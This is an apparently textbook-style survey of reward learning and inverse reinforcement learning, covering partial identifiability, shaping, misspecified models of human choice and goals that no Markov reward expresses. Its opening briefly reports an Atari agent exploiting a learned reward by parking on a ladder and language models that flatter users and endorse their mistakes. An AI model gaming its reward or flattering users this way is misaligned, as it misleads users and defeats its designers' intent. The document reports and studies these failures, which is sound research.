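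The theorem covers one artificial task, and a reward learned in practice is unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value. But something similar happened in a video game. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained Atari agents on demonstrations and comparisons. In one of the games, Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues recount that the learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

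Language models trained on people's ratings have a related fault. They tend to flatter users and agree with their mistaken opinions, because raters often prefer answers that match what they already believe.

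## What observed choices cannot reveal about a reward

If raters prefer flattery, collecting more of their answers will not correct the errors this causes in a reward model. Even when people choose exactly as the program assumes, their choices may not fully determine the reward. A reward is identifiable from some kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it. In most cases, the data determine the reward only up to certain changes, and the reward is then called partially identifiable.

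In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward leave each of the main kinds of data unchanged. They treat a kind of data as a function f of the reward. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the two rewards produce the same data, so more data of that kind will not distinguish them. Let g(R) be whatever the designer wants to compute from the reward, such as the set of optimal policies. The ambiguity is harmless if g(R₁) = g(R₂) whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂).

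### What each kind of data leaves open

The table gives their main results, which hold when the observer has unlimited data, knows the transition probabilities and γ, and has the right model of how the person chooses. The reward may depend on the state an action leads to.

| Data | Changes to the reward that leave no trace |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
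| Boltzmann or maximum-causal-entropy behaviour in every state | Potential-based shaping; moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average |
| Boltzmann comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential-based shaping with the same potential in every starting state; changes to transitions that the agent cannot reach |
| Boltzmann comparisons of clips of any length | Changes to impossible transitions |
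| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | Changes to impossible transitions; multiplying all rewards by a positive number; in some tasks, other changes that keep the rewards in the same order and zero at zero |

Potential-based shaping is among the undetectable changes in each of the first three rows. It leaves optimal behaviour unchanged, which makes it safe to use but impossible to detect from behaviour.

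Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derived the whole family of compatible rewards for the maximum-causal-entropy model, where the reward depends on the state and action. In that model, the policy is π(a | s) = exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/λ), where λ measures how random the choices are, and Q(s, a) is the reward plus the discounted average of V over the next states. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

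R(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The observer knows everything on the right except V, and Cao and colleagues proved that every choice of V gives a reward that fits the policy. The last two terms are the average shaping reward for the potential −V. Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, but the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy contains only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one unknown for each state.

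*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits this theorem to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions, in tasks with a fixed number of steps. In that setting, the reward can also change freely on transitions that the expert makes with probability zero.

Some researchers deal with the ambiguity by adding a rule that selects one reward compatible with the observed choices. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) imposes a normalisation, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the reward is sparse or has low rank, meaning that a few patterns generate the whole table of rewards. Ng and Russell used a penalty on large rewards for the same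 purpose in 2000. Such rules produce a single reward, but it is the person's own only if her reward happens to satisfy the rule.

Comparisons of clips can reveal more, and mistakes make them more informative. If the lawn's owner compares the delivery robot's two routes and never errs, her answers show only that c is above 2. If she instead follows Boltzmann choice with β = 1 and picks the long route 73% of the time, c must be 3. Error-free answers may not even be enough to find the best policy when outcomes are random. Suppose the observer learns only the order of three single-step rewards, which could be 0, 1 and 3 or 0, 1 and 1.5. An even chance of the best or the worst is worth 1.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, so it is better than a certain reward of 1 only in the first.

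The result for clips assumes that people judge them by summed reward. If people judge by regret, their answers reveal only advantages, which again are the same whatever shaping potential is added to the reward. If they judge by how promising the final state looks, a program that assumes summed reward can learn to reward states that are only useful as steps toward the goal.

### When the ambiguity matters

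A designer runs little risk by using a learned reward in the environment where she learned it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that all the rewards compatible with Boltzmann or maximum-causal-entropy behaviour rank all policies in the same order. Optimal behaviour, however, generally determines only which policies are best. This can matter because an agent that stops learning early may settle on a policy that the learned reward ranks second and the true reward ranks last.

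The ambiguity becomes dangerous when the discount factor or the dynamics change. Suppose a courier at the depot can deliver a parcel immediately for a reward of 5, or go to a shop first for a reward of 0 and then deliver from there for a reward of 6. At γ = 0.9, the route through the shop is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so she prefers it.

Adding a potential of 100 at the shop and 0 elsewhere makes the reward 90 for reaching the shop and 6 − 100 = −94 for delivering from there. The shop route is still worth 90 − 0.9 × 94 = 5.4, so no record of the courier's choices can distinguish the two rewards. But for a robot that plans with γ = 0.91, the shop route is worth 5.46 under the original reward, so the robot takes it, and 90 − 0.91 × 94 = 4.46 under the shaped reward, so the robot delivers at once.

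Skalse and Abate, who give a three-state example with this structure, proved that the problem is general. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small distance guarantees that optimising one reward does little harm as measured by the other. If the discount factor changes at all and actions affect what happens next, rewards that fit the same behaviour can be at distance 1.

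The same is true if the transition probabilities change in even one state. In their example, a person moves on a slippery grid, where trying to go right is equally likely to move them straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. A reward of 1 for each of these moves averages 1, as does a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first reward favours going right and the second penalises it.

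These are worst cases. Changing γ from 0.9 to 0.91 reversed the robot's choice only because the second reward contained numbers like 90 and −94, which would be unlikely under a sensible prior. Skalse and Abate agree that considering only likely rewards can lead to better guarantees. But the slippery grid example doesn't depend on large numbers, and neither does the muddy pavement example, where a robot trained on learned advantages of 0 and −1 took the wrong route.

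### Watching the same reward in different settings

A second courier who discounts differently may reveal a potential that is undetectable only at the first courier's discount factor. Suppose she has the same reward but γ = 0.8, and her choices follow a Boltzmann distribution with β = 1. If the shop has an unknown potential X, she values the shop route at 0.9X + 0.8(6 − X) = 4.8 + 0.1X and delivering at once at 5. If she stops at the shop 45% of the time, X must be 0. If X were 100, she would almost always stop there.

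Cao and colleagues proved that observing behaviour under two discount factors, or two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, can determine the reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into one that a computer can check for two experts. Both experts must have the same reward and follow the maximum-causal-entropy model, and the observer must know their policies, discount factors and transition probabilities. Each expert's policy gives a formula for the reward in terms of that expert's V. Setting the two formulas equal gives nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2n − 1, which leaves one degree of freedom.

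If the experts differ only in their discount factors, the condition is simpler. Let Pₐ be the table of transition probabilities for action a. The differences P₁ − Pₐ, stacked for all the other actions, must have rank n − 1. The shop example has three places, so the rank should be 2, but it is 1 because the courier has a choice only at the depot. Her choices determine the shop's potential but not the depot's, because she never returns to the depot. This matters only if a later task includes a way back there.

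Some rewards cannot be identified no matter how many experts are observed. Rolland and colleagues proved this for tasks in which part of the state, such as the weather or the stock market, changes regardless of what anyone does. A courier may hate rain, but if none of her actions affects how long she spends in it, her behaviour cannot show this. A robot with the same choices does not need this information, but it would if it could avoid the rain by taking a tunnel.

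A designer often doesn't need to identify the reward completely. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which observing two experts is enough to train an optimal agent in a third environment, even though the experts' reward remains ambiguous. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a guarantee for environments with linearly independent transition matrices. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of known features also helps, because it leaves fewer unknowns. In practice the observer must estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can change the rank of a matrix, so Rolland and colleagues derived a separate condition for estimates.

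An experimenter can also design the environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh distinguished ambiguity that no experiment can remove, such as the scale of the reward, from ambiguity that better experiments can remove. They showed that an experimenter who can choose any dynamics needs only a few environments to remove all of the latter. If the choice is restricted, an experimenter can use a simple greedy rule to learn nearly as much as possible from a fixed number of environments.

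Amin, Jiang and Singh developed this into *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). A person has a fixed but unknown reward, and each new task adds a known reward to it. The robot attempts each task, and whenever its behaviour falls too far short of what she wants, she demonstrates the right behaviour. If the robot chooses the tasks, the number of demonstrations grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. For example, adding a known bonus b for crossing the lawn tests whether c exceeds 2 + b. Six well-chosen values of b, some of them negative, narrow the range of possible values of c from 6 to less than 0.1.

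If someone else chooses the tasks, the robot may never learn the whole reward, but Amin and colleagues bounded the number of times its loss can exceed a tolerated level ε. With d features, the bound is of order d² log(d/ε). Limiting these failures seems a better target than identifying the reward, because the robot needs to learn only the parts of the reward that matter for its tasks. But the bound requires the person to demonstrate optimally, and more tasks do not help to tell a preference from a mistake.

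### Preferences and mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who knows a person's whole policy π but not how rational the person is. It describes the person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π.

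Every reward fits, because for any R there is a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Suppose a courier always goes round the lawn. The obvious explanation is that she minds damaging the grass and plans well, but at least four others fit her behaviour perfectly:

- She has no preferences, and her planner produces this route whatever she wants.
- She gets a reward of 1 for each action that she in fact takes and 0 for any other, and looks only one step ahead.
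- She gets −1 for each action that she takes and 0 for any other, and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- She has the opposite of the sensible reward, so she wants to damage the lawn and hates delivering parcels, but her planner always does the opposite of what would serve her.

Watching a person in more environments doesn't narrow down her reward, since each explanation of her choices can be extended to cover whatever she does there. If a robot cannot rule out any reward, acting cautiously doesn't protect it from high regret either. Whatever policy it follows, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

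Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the first three strange pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program that produces any fitting pair needs only a few more symbols to apply p to R and obtain π, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. A program that produces π needs only a few more symbols to produce any of the three strange pairs, so they are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

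The sensible pair probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify every bias and its strength, though Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this. They point out that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and that people change their own judgements when someone argues with them, so the policy alone probably does not determine the biases and their strengths. The comparison with the fourth explanation doesn't depend on the conjecture. That explanation only adds two minus signs to the sensible pair, so it is almost exactly as complex.

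The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a very short name. But to design that language, they would already have to know which pair is sensible.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation cannot supply. People evidently share some of these, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists two ways researchers have tried to model people better. One is to write known biases into the planner, as Evans and others did for people who overvalue the near future. The other is to learn the planner from data, which Shah and others tried in 2019. They either assumed that people are close to noisily rational or first trained on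 tasks where the reward was known, and they ran into serious practical difficulties.

Another reply is to use evidence besides actions. The courier could say that she likes the grass, or that she took the long way by mistake. But in the formal argument her speech is also part of her policy, and under the fourth explanation everything she says could be the reverse of the truth. Her statements help only if the observer assumes that they are usually sincere. Few people would object to that assumption, or to the assumption that people do not systematically pursue the opposite of what they want. The theorem is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to infer values from behaviour without assumptions, but less of a problem for a designer who is willing to make a few and can defend them.

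### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Even a reasonable model of how people choose will be wrong in some details. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors still lead to a reward that ranks all policies correctly. If the designer assumes the person is optimal, no error is safe. With the Boltzmann or maximum-causal-entropy model, the designer can be wrong about the person's reliability, but nothing else. If the designer needs only the right optimal policies, the Boltzmann model can be much less accurate, as long as in every state the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

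An error in the assumed reliability β is harmless when all the rewards are unknown, because it only multiplies the whole reward by a constant, but it can matter when the observer has already fixed part of the reward. Suppose the courier who goes round the lawn nine times in ten has β = ½, but the observer assumes β = 1. If all the rewards are unknown, he may infer −0.5 for each step and −3.2 for the lawn instead of −1 and −6.4, which leads to the same behaviour. But if he has fixed the reward for a step at −1, he infers a lawn penalty of c = 4.2, and with this estimate the robot wrongly crosses the grass after the roadworks.

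None of the three models tolerates even a small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate also proved that for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, a tiny error in the assumed policy can lead to a very large error in the reward. Their proof relies on people who hardly care about the outcome. A courier who barely prefers the pavement takes it slightly more than half the time, and a small error can make that look like slightly less than half. Such people are probably rare, and mistakes about them do little harm. In experiments by Chan and others (2021), which Skalse and Abate cite, wrong models of human biases led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced them. These experiments suggest that improving the model is still worthwhile, even though the theorems rule out a guarantee for every case.

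The discount factor is a particular worry because people may not discount by a constant factor. Psychologists often find that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) instead of γᵗ. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the results 30 and going home 0. With k = 1, the full plan looks better than going home before the purchase, because it is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

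A person who does not foresee this change buys the membership but doesn't use it. One who foresees it never buys a membership, and one who sticks to her first plan exercises. An observer who assumes that the first person discounts exponentially and makes no mistakes must conclude that she does not mind paying for a membership she won't use.

Skalse and Abate proved that a person's behaviour can leave the reward ambiguous even when their true discount function is known. They added Boltzmann noise to each of the three kinds of planner, in tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps. For the two kinds that follow their current preferences, behaviour determines the reward up to a modified form of potential-based shaping. For all three, behaviour generally doesn't determine which policy would be best under exponential discounting. The exception in their theorem requires γ to equal the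 ratio of the person's first two weights, which is ½ in the gym example. A designer who plans with a γ near 1 so that a robot serves the person's long-term interests cannot rely on the person's behaviour alone. The paper leaves open how inaccurate the inferred reward becomes when the assumed discount function is wrong.

### Goals that no reward expresses

All these results assume that the person has a reward to find. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and others proved that some goals cannot be expressed by any reward on states and actions. This holds whether goals are stated as sets of acceptable policies, orderings of policies, or orderings of trajectories.

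Suppose the delivery robot passes two forks on every trip and can go left or right at each. The owner will accept either side, as long as it is the same at both forks, so that her neighbours know where to expect the robot. The robot's state at the second fork does not include what it did at the first, so the return is the sum of one reward for each fork. The returns of left-left and right-right therefore add up to the same total as those of left-right and right-left. Any reward that gives both acceptable policies the highest possible return must then give it to the other two as well, which makes all four optimal.

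The designer can fix this by adding the first choice to the state, but she must know that this is what the owner cares about. Abel et al. give polynomial-time algorithms that take an environment and a goal of one of the three kinds and either construct a suitable reward or establish that none exists.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and others, 2023) addresses the opposite question of what must be true of a person's preferences for a reward to capture them. Its first four conditions are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, applied to whole histories. The person must be able to compare any two options, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. Mixing each of two options with the same third option, in the same probabilities, must not change which of the two she prefers. If she ranks one option between two others, some gamble between those two must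 be exactly as good to her.

The fifth condition concerns time. Let t be a single step, and let A and B be two possible continuations. With no discounting, the person must be indifferent between these gambles:

- an even chance of t followed by A, or of B alone
- an even chance of t followed by B, or of A alone

If rewards are summed, both gambles are worth half the sum of t, A and B. With a discount factor γ, the first option in each gamble must have probability 1/(1 + γ) instead of one half. Bowling and colleagues proved that the five conditions hold exactly when some reward, with discounting that may vary from step to step, represents the preferences.

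The lawn's owner violates the fifth condition. Let t be a left turn at the first fork, A a left turn at the second fork, and B a right turn at the second fork. The first gamble may produce left-left, which she accepts, while the second may produce left-right, which she does not. If she has no preference between A and B alone, she still prefers the first gamble.

None of the three approaches detects this by itself. A shaping reward helps the robot learn whatever reward the designer wrote, even if that reward scores all four policies equally. Standard gambles about each fork separately would show that the owner is indifferent between left and right. If she demonstrates left-left on some days and right-right on others, an inverse method that leaves the first choice out of the state will infer that both sides are equally good at each fork, and the robot will take different sides at the two forks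 on about half its trips.
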